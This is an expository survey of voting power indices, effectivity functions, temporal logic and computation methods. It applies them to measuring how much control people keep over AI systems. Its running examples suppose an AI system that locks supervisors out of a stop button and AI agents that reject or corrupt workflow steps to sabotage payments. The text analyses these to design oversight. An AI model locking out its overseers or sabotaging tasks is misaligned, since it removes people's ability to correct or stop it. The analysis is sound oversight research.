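That last result holds only if an honest agent always gets the best item on its menu. The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that this condition is equivalent to *strategy-proofness*, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting. Basteck and Lojkine require strategy-proofness throughout.

Under plurality voting, a group may have to misreport its preferences to get the best outcome available to it. Suppose a hiring committee has a group of six that votes for x, a group of five that votes for y, and a group of three that likes z best, then y, then x. If the group of three votes honestly for z, x wins, but if it votes for y, y wins. Its menu is therefore {x, y}, and honest voting gives it the worse of the two. Basteck and Lojkine cite an argument by Itai Sher that counts of deciding votes overestimate voters' freedom of choice under rules like this. The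 other groups may be misreporting too, so holding their reports fixed is no longer the same as holding their preferences fixed.

The machine has the same problem when someone ranks a pause last. Suppose P wants the machine to continue but would rather it shut down than pause, perhaps because a half-finished batch will spoil. If Q presses "shut down" and P honestly presses "continue", the machine pauses, so P would do better to press "shut down" too. If nobody ranks a pause last, pressing honestly is always best, and menus are a sound measure of influence.

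Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if a rule accepts every possible ranking and can produce at least three outcomes, it is either a dictatorship or not strategy-proof, meaning that some voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. Menus therefore suit settings where preferences have some structure, such as an agreed order of outcomes from mild to drastic. Basteck and Lojkine hope to extend the approach to other games, where a change in one player's behaviour leads the rest to adapt.

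Felsenthal and Machover would object to any use of preferences because, in their view, an analyst who brings in members' actual interests risks measuring who *does* get what instead of who *can* get what. Basteck and Lojkine reply that they fix only the other agents' preferences and vary the agent's own, so a menu still describes what the agent could do. This is a good answer for influence but a weaker one for enforcement, since an item can disappear from an agent's menu when another agent's preferences change.

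Menus have an advantage when a decision gives different things to different agents. Basteck and Lojkine call an agent's influence on its own part of the outcome *freedom*, and its influence on other agents' parts *power over others*. Suppose three agents choose in turn from objects a, b and c, and agents 2 and 3 both rank them in that order. Agent 1 can take any of the three objects. Agent 2 then gets b if agent 1 took a, and gets a otherwise. So agent 1 has a menu of three objects for itself and a menu of two for agent 2. In a vote, everybody shares one outcome, so the two kinds of influence have the same size.

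The distinction also helps with the machine's two speeds. When measuring freedom, Basteck and Lojkine count two outcomes as one if the agent would be indifferent between them under every preference it could have. They do this to address an old problem in the study of freedom of choice, in which adding a red car to a menu that already includes a blue one appears to make someone freer. Counting outcomes this way would also remove the artificial rise in the AI system's score if no one cared about the speed.

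### Votes and outcomes on a scale

A *(j,k) simple game* models decisions whose outcomes have a natural order, such as continue, pause and shut down, ordered from mildest to most drastic. Each voter picks one of j levels, the group's decision is one of k levels, and raising a vote never lowers the decision. If everyone votes for the lowest level, the group gets the lowest, and likewise for the highest. An ordinary simple game is the case j = k = 2.

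*Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem, 2020) extends the roll call to these games. Voters announce random levels in random order, and each announcement may rule out some possible results. A voter's score is the average share of the range of results that their announcement eliminates. In the paper's example, two voters each choose level 0, 1 or 2. The result is 2 if either voter chooses 2, and otherwise it is voter 2's choice. So voter 1 has the same effect by choosing 1 as by choosing 0, and the scores are 5/12 for voter 1 and 7/12 for voter 2.

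The machine fits this model if the AI system gets a third button that works exactly like "pause". The two thresholds are then at least a pause and a shutdown. Any one of the three can force at least a pause by pressing something above "continue", so each scores 1/3. A shutdown requires both people to press "shut down", so they score 1/2 each and the AI system scores 0. The averages are 5/12 for each person and 1/6 for the AI system. The effectivity function gives the same scores when half the weight is on "does it continue?" and half on "does it shut down?". Ordering the outcomes here amounts to choosing those weights, which leaves no weight for whether the machine pauses.

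Symmetry, efficiency, transfer and the null player axiom together single out the Shapley–Shubik index for simple games, but they don't single out one index when there are three or more voting levels. Suppose a proposal gets full approval if voter 1 chooses at least the middle of three levels and voter 2 chooses the highest, and no approval otherwise. The index of Kurz and colleagues gives voter 1 a score of 1/3 and voter 2 a score of 2/3. Another index measures each coalition's effect while everyone outside it votes for the middle level. It gives voter 1 a score of 0, because the proposal needs only a middle-level vote from voter 1. Both indices satisfy all four axioms.

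Kurz and colleagues exclude such rivals by adding an axiom based on a coalition's *average strength*, which is how far the result moves, averaged over the outsiders' votes, when all the coalition's members switch from the lowest level to the highest. If the average strengths in one game are a mixture of those in other games, the axiom requires the power scores to be the same mixture. Two different games can have identical average strengths, and the axiom then requires identical scores. This is a strong demand, and anyone who rejects it has to justify the index by the roll call instead.

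Some decisions, such as setting a tax rate, have no natural steps. In *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions*, Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2019) let votes and results lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and treat simple games and (j,k) games as special cases. The options must lie on one line, so the method doesn't apply to a choice among suppliers. They also note that policies with several dimensions are significantly different.

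Members' voting power can depend heavily on the rule for combining their votes. In Napel's council, three members hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes and set a budget on a scale from 0 to 1. If the result is the weighted median, any two members outweigh the third, so each has an index of 1/3. If the result is the weighted average, each member's vote narrows the range of possible budgets by that member's weight, so the indices are 48, 37 and 15 percent.

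The smallest member scores lower under the average than under the median but can guarantee more. By naming 1, it ensures a budget of at least 0.15 whatever the others do, while under the median it can guarantee nothing alone. Members also have a reason to exaggerate under the average, because one who wants a budget of 0.6 and expects a lower result should name a figure above 0.6. Under the median, a member who only wants the result as close as possible to a favourite figure has no such reason.

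## Decisions that unfold over time, and computing the scores

Most of the decisions discussed so far end after one round of choices. When people supervise an AI system for months, the outcomes they can force later depend on what they and the system do now.

Suppose two people, P and Q, supervise an AI system, A, that runs a machine. In every round, all three know the machine's state and choose at the same time.

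| State | What the people can do | What the AI system can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | Either can stop the machine. If neither does, the two together can move it to Delegated | Nothing that changes the state |
| Delegated | The two together can stop the machine | If the people don't stop it, return it to Supervised, move it to Locked or leave it in Delegated |
| Locked | Nothing | Return it to Supervised or leave it in Locked |
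| Stopped | Nothing | Nothing |

### A simple game at every state

The target is now a property φ of the whole course of events, such as "the machine eventually stops". *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) is a formal language for what coalitions can bring about over time. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-time temporal logic*, write ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ for "coalition C has a strategy that guarantees φ". A strategy tells the members what to do in every situation that might arise, and *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) spells out that it has to work "no matter what other agents do". This is the standard that effectivity functions apply to a single round. (Pauly's [C]φ looks one step ahead, while ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ can look any number of steps ahead.)

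For each state s, define

v_s(C) = 1 if ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true at s, and v_s(C) = 0 otherwise.

Adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, just as in a single round. Each state therefore has its own simple game, unless φ is already certain or impossible there.

We can find the states where a coalition can force a stop by working backwards from Stopped. Starting with a set that contains only Stopped, we add every state from which the coalition can reach the set in one round whatever the others do, and repeat until nothing changes. P and A can reach Stopped from Supervised, because P can press the button there. A can bring the machine back to Supervised from Delegated or Locked, so the next step adds those two states. P and Q can reach Stopped from Supervised and from Delegated. From Locked they depend on A, so Locked is never added to their set.

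| State | Minimal winning coalitions | Shapley–Shubik: each person | Shapley–Shubik: A | Power to initiate a stop: each person | Power to initiate a stop: A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | P; Q | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Delegated | Any two of the three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Locked | A with either person | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

### Following the score

As the machine goes from Supervised to Delegated to Locked, the sum of the people's Shapley–Shubik indices falls from 100 to 67 to 33 percent. Each person's Banzhaf measure is 1/2 in both Supervised and Delegated and 1/4 in Locked, so it does not reflect the first change, in which P and Q each lose the ability to stop the machine alone.

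Either person can prevent the move to Delegated by refusing to agree. A alone can make the move to Locked, and the people can prevent it only by stopping the machine at once. A company that logged the score every day would record 67 percent for as long as the machine stayed in Delegated, although A could halve that score in a single round. It would be sensible to also log the lowest score to which A can push the people without their agreement, which is 100 percent in Supervised and 33 percent in Delegated.

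ATL can also express the worry directly, because one formula can contain another:

⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ always (the machine is running and ⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ eventually it stops).

In words, the people can keep the machine running for as long as they like without losing the ability to stop it. This is true in Supervised but false in Delegated, where they must stop it immediately or risk losing that ability.

"Eventually" sets no deadline, which is a serious omission for a stop button. If φ is instead "the machine stops within one round", nothing changes in Supervised, but in Locked no coalition wins and everybody scores zero. In Delegated, only P and Q together can meet the deadline, since getting A to return the machine to Supervised takes an extra round. Each person's Shapley–Shubik index there rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though P and Q have lost two of their three ways to stop the machine. Each person's power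 to initiate a stop falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is more sensible.

### Whose obedience matters

A coalition can also "win" in a weaker or stronger sense than having a strategy. *Scientia Potentia Est* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2011) cites a 2009 construction that uses power indices to measure how much it matters whether each agent complies with a *normative system*, a set of prohibitions on what agents may do. In this construction, a coalition wins if the goal is certain once its members obey the prohibitions, whatever everyone else does.

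An example shows how this differs from ATL. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, and a person, H, share one master key. Whoever holds it can keep it or pass it to anyone. A has it now, and the goal is for H to get it eventually. The rules forbid either agent from keeping the key for another round and forbid B from giving it to A.

If only A obeys, A may pass the key to B, who can keep it forever. If only B obeys, A can keep it. If both obey, the key reaches H after one or two passes, so A and B score 1/2 each and H scores zero. But A could force the goal alone by handing the key straight to H, so in the ATL game A scores 1 and B scores zero. The rules permit this but don't require it. If they also forbade A to pass the key to B, A would score 1 in both games.

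ATL requires only one good strategy, while the compliance game requires every permitted course of action to succeed. The compliance game suits an organization that can train or instruct its AI agents to follow rules but can't count on them to pick the best action the rules allow. It also shows which agent's disobedience would do the most damage.

The compliance game is a simple game only if a goal that has been secured stays secured when more agents obey. This holds when the goal is to make an outcome certain, because each additional agent that obeys removes some possible courses of events and adds none (as long as the rules always leave an agent something to do). It can fail when the goal is to keep an outcome possible. For example, "H still has a chance of getting the key" may be lost when another agent starts to obey.

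The 2011 paper itself scores agents on their knowledge. A coalition wins if its members' pooled information settles a question, in this case whether a share price will rise. One agent knows that sales are up and that the new chief executive has signed a contract. A second knows that higher sales mean a higher price, and a third knows that the signature does. A coalition wins only if it includes the first agent and at least one of the others, so the Banzhaf shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, as in the payment system. Ågotnes and colleagues warn that in some models a group's pooled information settles a question, but its members can't work out the answer by telling each other what they know.

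### Scoring the decision points

One can also score the points in a process where somebody makes a choice, rather than people and AI systems. Mascle, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility and verification*, treat the states of a system as the players. Whoever controls a state chooses which state comes next. A set of states wins if someone who controls exactly those states can force φ against an adversary who controls all the others. A state's *importance* is its Shapley–Shubik index in this game. Equivalently, suppose someone controls every state and gives them up one by one in random order. A state's importance is the probability that they lose the ability to force φ when they give up that state.

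The example is a system that keeps testing a server. At "check", the system sends a request, and the server either answers correctly or fails. After a correct answer, the system waits at "ok" before testing again. The goal is to test the server infinitely often and get only finitely many wrong answers. In a second version, the system can send its request at "check" to either of two servers.

| State | What its controller chooses | Importance with one server | Importance with two servers |
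| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ok | Whether to test again or keep waiting | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First server | Whether to answer correctly | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Backup server | Whether to answer correctly | | 1/6 |
| check | Which server to ask | 0 | 1/6 |

With one server, the player needs "ok" and the server. With two, the player needs "ok" and any two of the other three states, so that either both servers work or "check" always queries the one that does. This is the same rule as the one requiring one person and two of three AI agents, with "ok" in the person's place. Adding the backup reduces the first server's importance by two thirds and gives "check" some importance, where it had none with one server. An older measure, the *degree of responsibility*, depends only on the size of the smallest set of other states with which a state can make the difference. Mascle and colleagues point out that a version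 adapted to this game gives all four states 1/3, and so doesn't show that "ok" is the only state the player always needs.

If one operator controls several states, those states count as one player. Suppose an AI system runs both "check" and the backup server. It then needs only "ok" to reach the goal, so it scores 1/2, "ok" scores 1/2 and the first server becomes a null player. When the AI system's two states counted as separate players, their scores added up to only 1/3.

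The scores can help a designer decide where to put a person, but the designer also has to know whether that person is meant to make the system succeed or make it fail. A person at "ok" can make the system fail by waiting forever, but would need to control two more states to make it succeed. The importance of "ok" is 1/2 for both goals, because these games are determined and replacing φ with its negation gives the dual game.

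*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) extends the construction to systems with chance. A coalition's value becomes the highest probability of φ it can enforce, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The relay in the earlier stop button, which works 999 times in 1,000, no longer has to be a player. The person can enforce a stop with probability 0.999 and nobody else can enforce one at all, so the person's score is 0.999 instead of one half.

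Baier and colleagues also separate forward-looking scores, which concern what players could still bring about, from backward-looking ones, which concern responsibility for something that has happened. Suppose the machine has moved from Supervised to Delegated to Locked. Looking forward, A has an index of 2/3 for stopping it and each person has 1/6. Looking back, P and Q could each have prevented the lockout by refusing to delegate, and A could have prevented it by not locking them out. Each bears 1/3 of the responsibility because each could have prevented it alone at some point. A stricter version counts players only if they knew they had this power. If P and Q had no way of knowing that A could lock them out, A bears all the responsibility.

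Researchers are still extending backward-looking responsibility. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) applies it to a wider range of goals, and *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individual players when chance affects the outcome.

### Completing a task and forcing it

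Companies usually describe their procedures as workflows, which list the steps and the staff or systems allowed to perform each one. In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues compute indices from these descriptions. Their work is aimed at organizations that are handing steps over to AI agents. They model a workflow as a *Petri net*, a diagram in which each step uses up tokens from some places and puts tokens in others, so a step can't happen before the steps it depends on. A coalition wins if its members can together perform every step in at least one way of completing the workflow.

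In the "bottleneck" workflow, three agents can all perform the first two steps, but only agent 1 can perform the third. In the "skewed" parallel workflow, all three can perform the opening and closing steps, which are separated by two required branches. Either agent 1 or agent 2 can do one branch, but only agent 3 can do the other.

| Workflow | Minimal winning coalitions | Shapley–Shubik (agents 1, 2, 3) | Banzhaf share (agents 1, 2, 3) |
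| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottleneck | Agent 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Skewed parallel | Agents 1 and 3; agents 2 and 3 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |

The scores for the bottleneck stay at 1, 0 and 0 if agent 3 also loses the right to perform the second step. Marino and colleagues regard this as a lack of nuance and propose a simpler *usability index*, based on how many steps an agent can perform and how many others can perform them. Losing the second step lowers agent 3's index from 0.296 to 0.204. But this index measures participation, and agent 3 already had no power, at least in the sense of what coalitions can complete.

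A more serious problem is that Marino and colleagues assume agents take every opportunity to act as the design intends, so a coalition wins if it *can* complete the workflow, even if it cannot *force* completion. Suppose instead that any agent allowed to perform a step may get to it first and reject the file, which ends the workflow. A coalition can then guarantee completion only if it contains every agent allowed to perform at least one step. All three agents can perform the first step in both workflows, so only the coalition of all three wins.

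| Workflow | Shapley–Shubik, nobody resists | Shapley–Shubik, outsiders may reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottleneck | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Skewed parallel | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

If agent 1 is a person who signs off on payments and agents 2 and 3 are AI systems that prepare them, the original scores make the person look like a dictator. The person can make any payment alone when the AI systems don't interfere. But if an AI system can reject or corrupt a file at the first step, the person needs its cooperation to get a payment through.

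The two definitions can also lead a designer to opposite choices. Allowing another agent to perform a step never makes it harder to complete the workflow unopposed, and often makes it easier. But when outsiders can reject a file, the same permission adds another agent whose cooperation is needed. A company that gives several AI agents access to every step to guard against breakdowns therefore makes sabotage easier.

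Marino and colleagues include opponents in one example, a model of table football in which the other team may intercept a pass. A coalition's value in this model is its probability of scoring, rather than 0 or 1. When a team with two defenders, five midfielders and three attackers plays alone, the defenders have about 33 percent of the team's total Shapley–Shubik score and the attackers about 37 percent. Against a team with four defenders, three midfielders and three attackers, the defenders' share falls to about 6 percent and the attackers' rises to about 49 percent. However, the opponents intercept at fixed rates and never choose the response that would most reduce the team's chance of scoring. Fixed rates are a reasonable model of ordinary interference, but ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is the right test for an AI system that might work against the people.

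### Counting the coalitions

The direct way to compute an index is *enumeration*, which means checking whether each possible coalition wins. Kempinski and Kachman (2025) note in *InfluenceNet* that ten players have 1,024 possible coalitions and twenty have 1,048,576. Each additional player doubles the number. Twenty players also have more than two billion billion orderings, but computing the Shapley–Shubik index doesn't require listing them, because its formula gives each coalition a weight that depends only on its size.

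For weighted votes, a much faster method is *dynamic programming*, which counts coalitions by their total votes without listing them. To find Germany's swings in the Council of 1958, we start with only the empty coalition, which has no votes, and bring in the other five countries one at a time. Each existing coalition can either stay as it is or gain the new country, so for a country with w votes, we shift a copy of the current counts by w places and add it to the original counts.

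| Total votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France and Italy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belgium and the Netherlands added | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Luxembourg added | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Germany had four votes and a proposal needed 12, so Germany had a swing wherever the other members of a coalition held between eight and 11 votes. The last row gives 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10 swings. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the table also has to record how many members each coalition has.

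The same calculation can be written compactly as a product of factors (1 + x^w), one for each of the other countries, where w is the country's number of votes. The coefficient of x^j in the product is the number of coalitions with exactly j votes. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, multiply these factors with the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique for large products. With n players and a quota of q, the best earlier methods took on the order of nq steps to find every player's Banzhaf measure and n²q steps for the Shapley–Shubik index. Their methods take on the order of n + q log q and nq log q steps, respectively.

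A council of 100 members with a quota of 600 votes has about 10^30 coalitions, but the table for one member has only 600 columns and takes fewer than 60,000 additions to fill. The method works poorly when the quota is huge, as it may be for a company with billions of shares. Enumeration can then be better if there are few shareholders. Kakimura and Terai cite a refined version of enumeration by Bettina Klinz and Gerhard Woeginger that takes on the order of n² × 2^(n/2) steps for n players, so the exponential part for 40 players is about a million instead of a trillion.

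A game that comes from a workflow or a machine usually has no weights, so neither method of adding up votes applies. Even for weighted votes, computing either index exactly is *#P-complete* (pronounced "sharp P complete"). Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved this for the Shapley–Shubik index, and Kislaya Prasad and Jerry Kelly proved it for the Banzhaf index. The class NP contains problems that ask whether a solution exists, when a proposed solution is quick to check, and #P contains the problems of counting those solutions. A swing is such a solution, since one can check it with two additions, and computing an index requires counting all the swings. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in #P, so a fast way to compute either index would also give a fast way to count, for example, all the ways to satisfy any logical formula, and nobody knows of one.

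This concerns how the work grows in the worst case, so it is consistent with the fast methods for weighted votes. The running time of those methods depends on the size of the quota, and a 30-digit quota would need a table with far too many columns to compute.

### Sampling instead of counting

For large games without weights, one can estimate an index from random samples. In *Approximating power indices*, Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009) toss a coin for every player except i, form a coalition from those whose coin shows heads, and check whether i has a swing there. The share of samples with a swing estimates i's Banzhaf measure. For the Shapley–Shubik index, they draw a random ordering of the players and check whether i is pivotal.

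A general result about averages, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the error. With k samples, the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most

2 × exp(−2kε²).

Setting this equal to δ, the risk one is willing to take, and solving for k gives

k = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so k is ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,445. The number of players doesn't appear in the formula, so a game with 200 players needs no more samples than one with 20. This greatly weakens Marino and colleagues' conclusion that the indices are unsuitable for realistic workflows because computing time grows exponentially with the number of agents. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 100 times as many samples. In Bachrach and colleagues' experiments, the estimates were typically much more accurate than the bound guarantees.

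The guarantee limits only the absolute error, so it can be useless for a small score. Suppose 20 people each have a button that stops a machine on its own, which makes each person's Banzhaf measure 1/524,288. About 96 times in 100, a run of 18,445 samples will find no swings for a given person and estimate their score as zero. That is well within 0.01 of the true value, but a null player would get the same estimate, even though this person can stop the machine whenever they like. Sampling can't generally fix this by aiming for a small percentage error instead. Kakimura and Terai cite a proof that even approximating the Shapley–Shubik index to within a constant factor is intractable unless P = NP.

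Kempinski and Kachman train neural networks to predict the indices directly. They generated 200,000 random games for each training set and labelled them with estimates from 10,000 random samples per game. The networks are fast and their average errors are small, but they do worse on games with a different number of agents from those in training. A small average error over many games also doesn't guarantee a small error on the one game an organization cares about. Since sampling takes little computation, training a network seems worthwhile only for someone who has to score a great many games.

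### Deciding whether one coalition wins

All these step counts leave out the time each check takes. Checking a coalition in a weighted vote only requires adding up its members' weights, but in a game over time it requires finding out whether the coalition has a strategy to force the outcome, which may take longer than all the counting.

Checking an ATL formula is fairly fast. Alur and colleagues found that the time grows in proportion to the size of the game and the length of the formula. One backward search from Stopped finds every state where a given coalition wins, so eight searches, one for each coalition of P, Q and A, give all the scores in every state. The size of the game can be a problem, though, because it includes every combination of actions at every state. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations at a single state.

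ATL also limits what φ can describe. A richer version, ATL*, can combine conditions such as "if people keep asking for a stop, the machine eventually stops" in one guarantee, but checking that guarantee can take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n). Mascle and colleagues work out the computational complexity of each task separately.

| Goal | Does this set of states win? | Does this state ever have a swing? | What is its exact score? |
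| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a given state, or visit it infinitely often | Polynomial time | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Any combination of "infinitely often" conditions | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Polynomial memory |
| Any formula of linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing runs | Doubly exponential time | Doubly exponential time | Doubly exponential time |

(A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and may take exponential time.)

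Sampling helps a great deal in the first row, where a single check is easy but counting is hard. In the last row, a single check takes so much computation that going through every coalition adds little difficulty by comparison. Sampling would still require about 37,000 of these checks, two for each of the 18,445 sampled coalitions, so stating a simpler goal is the better remedy.

Some of the most useful facts need no counting at all. Ågotnes and colleagues write swings and vetoes as logical formulas that a *model checker*, a program that tests whether a formula is true of a system, can evaluate. Their formulas concern knowledge, but the pattern carries over to ATL:

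- P can force φ alone: ⟨⟨P⟩⟩φ
- P has a veto over φ: not ⟨⟨everyone except P⟩⟩φ
- P has a swing on joining C: ⟨⟨C and P⟩⟩φ, and not ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ

Each of the first two takes one check, however many players there are. Showing that P is a null player may take a check of the third kind for every coalition of the other players. An organization can therefore determine exactly whether a person can still stop a system, or whether the system can act without that person, even when it could only estimate the person's index.

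## Does the score match real influence?

Suppose a company lets an AI system pay invoices only after a person approves them. One reviewer compares every invoice with the order, while another approves everything within seconds. Both have a veto, the same swings and the same score on every index, because the same rule applies to them. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about what one can learn about influence from such a score, mostly using the European Union as their example.

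### What the rule leaves out

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, give two reasons not to apply the indices to the EU. Power indices either ignore members' preferences or include them by methods that give unstable and misleading results. They also can't represent the procedure surrounding a vote, above all who sets the agenda. The European Commission drafts a proposal, and the Council and the European Parliament may pass it back and forth several times before the Council's final vote, which is often a formality by then.

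Felsenthal and Machover accept much of this. From 1995 the four largest members of the Council had ten votes each out of 87, and nobody supposed that this made them equally influential. One government may have better diplomats than another, or care more about the issue. Equal votes equalized only the power that comes from the voting rule. Felsenthal and Machover compare this to equality before the law, which doesn't guarantee equal success in court. On this view an index is a tool for designing and judging constitutions, and it leaves out current preferences by design.

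*Strategic Power Revisited* (Napel and Widgrén, 2002) distinguishes two tasks that the dispute tends to confuse. The first is deciding which voting weights would be fair. This should ignore the members' present interests, which an election or an outbreak of mad-cow disease can change overnight. The second is advising someone in a particular negotiation, such as Margaret Thatcher during the talks on the Single European Act, and it requires knowing those interests. Similarly, a company may use an index to design an approval rule, but to work out whether last month's reviewers affected last month's payments, it needs to know the reviewers' interests at the time.

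Felsenthal and Machover reply to the objection about procedure that one can combine several bodies into a composite rule and score that. This works for a body that must give its consent. Scoring a proposer who picks the options requires the fuller model, which treats that choice as a move. Felsenthal and Machover also argue that the Council's long negotiations amount to a series of informal polls, conducted with the formal rule in mind. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how negotiators behave, which counting swings cannot establish.

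They also go beyond design and argue that, when nobody can foresee the issues or the alliances, treating all combinations of votes as equally likely gives the best available estimate of members' long-run influence. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, object that such results depend on how the analyst divides up the possible states of the world. The machine with two running speeds had this problem, because listing the speeds separately raised the AI system's average score although nobody cared about the speed.

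### Measurement without theory

The economist Max Albert criticised the assumption of equal probabilities in a 2003 article subtitled "Measurement without Theory". The assumption rests on the *principle of insufficient reason*, which assigns equal probabilities to cases when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If a review takes between one and two minutes and every duration is equally likely, half of all reviews take less than a minute and a half, or run at more than 40 an hour. But the principle also allows every rate between 30 and 60 an hour to be treated as equally likely, and then half of all reviews run at more than 45 an hour.

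Felsenthal and Machover answer that the contradiction arises only with infinitely many cases. A committee of n members can vote in exactly 2^n ways, none of which can be divided further, so there is only one way to spread the probability equally. The Banzhaf measure therefore avoids the contradiction, but models in which members have favourite points on a scale do not. The argument is also not evidence that real committees vote in all 2^n ways equally often.

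Albert argued more broadly that the theory has no falsifiable implications and is a branch of probability theory that political scientists can ignore. Several of the theory's defenders replied in the forum *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis*. In *The utility of the voting power approach*, Leech argues that the approach is much more general than the single assumption under attack, because it studies the outcomes a voting system can produce. He also gives a different reason for counting every combination once, which is that each member has the right to vote either way.

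Albert is right that an index by itself predicts nothing. "The person has a swing in three cases out of four" is a fact about a voting rule, and no observation of how people vote could refute it. That fact can still be useful, and adding an assumption about how people vote produces a testable prediction.

### Votes that are not coin tosses

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, carried out such a test on elections. If every voter tosses a coin, the result gets closer to fifty–fifty as the electorate grows, and the typical margin, as a share of the votes, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Large states should therefore have much closer elections than small ones. For every US state in every presidential election from 1960 to 2000, Gelman and colleagues compared the margin with the number of voters and fitted a curve of the form

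margin = c × n^α.

Coin tosses imply α = −0.5. If size has no effect on the margin, α = 0. The best fit was −0.16. Repeating the exercise for US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections from 1950 to 1998 gave an α closer to 0 than to −0.5 in every case. These tests left out contests where the loser had less than 10 percent of the vote.

Their explanation is that voters move together. A recession or scandal shifts opinion across a region or the whole country, and adding more voters from the same place doesn't average the shift away. To check this, they took presidential votes by congressional district, removed each year's national swing, and shuffled districts at random into artificial states. With the shared swings gone, the best-fitting α was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if every voter tossed a coin.

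The difference matters a great deal for the advice voting theorists give. Penrose wrote that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of four million. He reasoned that a citizen of the larger nation is a tenth as likely to decide a national vote, so that nation needs ten times the votes to compensate.

| How a citizen's chance of deciding the national vote depends on n | That chance in a nation 100 times as large | Votes needed to compensate |
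| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/√n (coin tosses) | 1/10 | 10 times as many |
| 1/n^0.9 (roughly what the data imply) | 1/63 | 63 times as many |
| 1/n (size doesn't affect margins) | 1/100 | 100 times as many |

Gelman and colleagues consider weights proportional to population basically fair, since that rule is simple and close to the data. Later theory also supports proportional weights. Petróczy cites work by Kurz and others in which square-root weights are fair only if citizens' preferences are independent, and proportional weights become fair again once constituencies differ in realistic ways.

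They don't accept the defence that an index is *a priori*. They agree that Utah shouldn't get extra electoral votes just because its elections are lopsided, but they argue that a rule for general use should fit the patterns found in every electoral system anyone has checked. They also reply to Leech's argument from rights that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, since a model can treat every voter alike and still have neighbours tend to vote the same way.

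This is a strong case against using coin tosses to equalize the influence of citizens. It is weaker against a score for a board of eight, because the data come from mass elections and the swings on a small board are the same whatever the members do. But the cause of the failure carries over, because AI systems that share a model or training data may also vote alike, as the three copies on the imaginary board did.

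### Testing the indices on shareholders

For shareholder votes, there is some independent evidence of who has control. Leech, in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, used it to test both indices on 444 large British companies in 1985 and 1986, none of which had a majority shareholder. The evidence came from case studies of American corporations in the 1920s, stock exchange rules and later research. According to these sources, a shareholder with more than 30 percent nearly always has working control, one with 20 to 30 percent often does, and one with less than 15 percent virtually never does. A good index should therefore be close to 1 for most of the large shareholders.

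The data covered only holdings above 0.25 percent, so Leech computed everything twice, once assuming the missing shares were held by as few owners as possible and once assuming they were spread among infinitely many. The ranges in the table come from these two calculations.

| Largest holder's share of votes | Companies | Banzhaf share of 0.9 or more | Shapley–Shubik index of 0.9 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
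| Over 40% | 19 | 18 | 3–4 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 14–15 | 0 |
| 20–30% | 85 | 7–14 | 0 |
| 15–20% | 42 | 0–3 | 0 |
| Under 15% | 268 | 0 | 0 |

Leech rejects the Shapley–Shubik index for this purpose and finds no reason to reject the Banzhaf index. The rejection of Shapley–Shubik is hard to dispute, but the conclusion about Banzhaf is a little generous, since "nearly always" above 30 percent meant 32 or 33 of 49 companies.

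At two of the companies, the largest shareholder had a similar stake: about 22 percent of Sun Life and about 23 percent of Liberty. The second-largest had 3 percent of Sun Life but almost 23 percent of Liberty, so only Sun Life's largest shareholder had no serious rival. The largest shareholder's Banzhaf share is at least 98 percent at Sun Life but between 20 and 23 percent at Liberty. The same shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index is nearly the same at both companies, 28 percent at Sun Life and 25 percent at Liberty.

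Petróczy calculates a simplified version, in which one member has 20 percent of the votes and many small members split the rest equally.

| Small members | Large member's Banzhaf share | Large member's Shapley–Shubik index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 48% | 25% |
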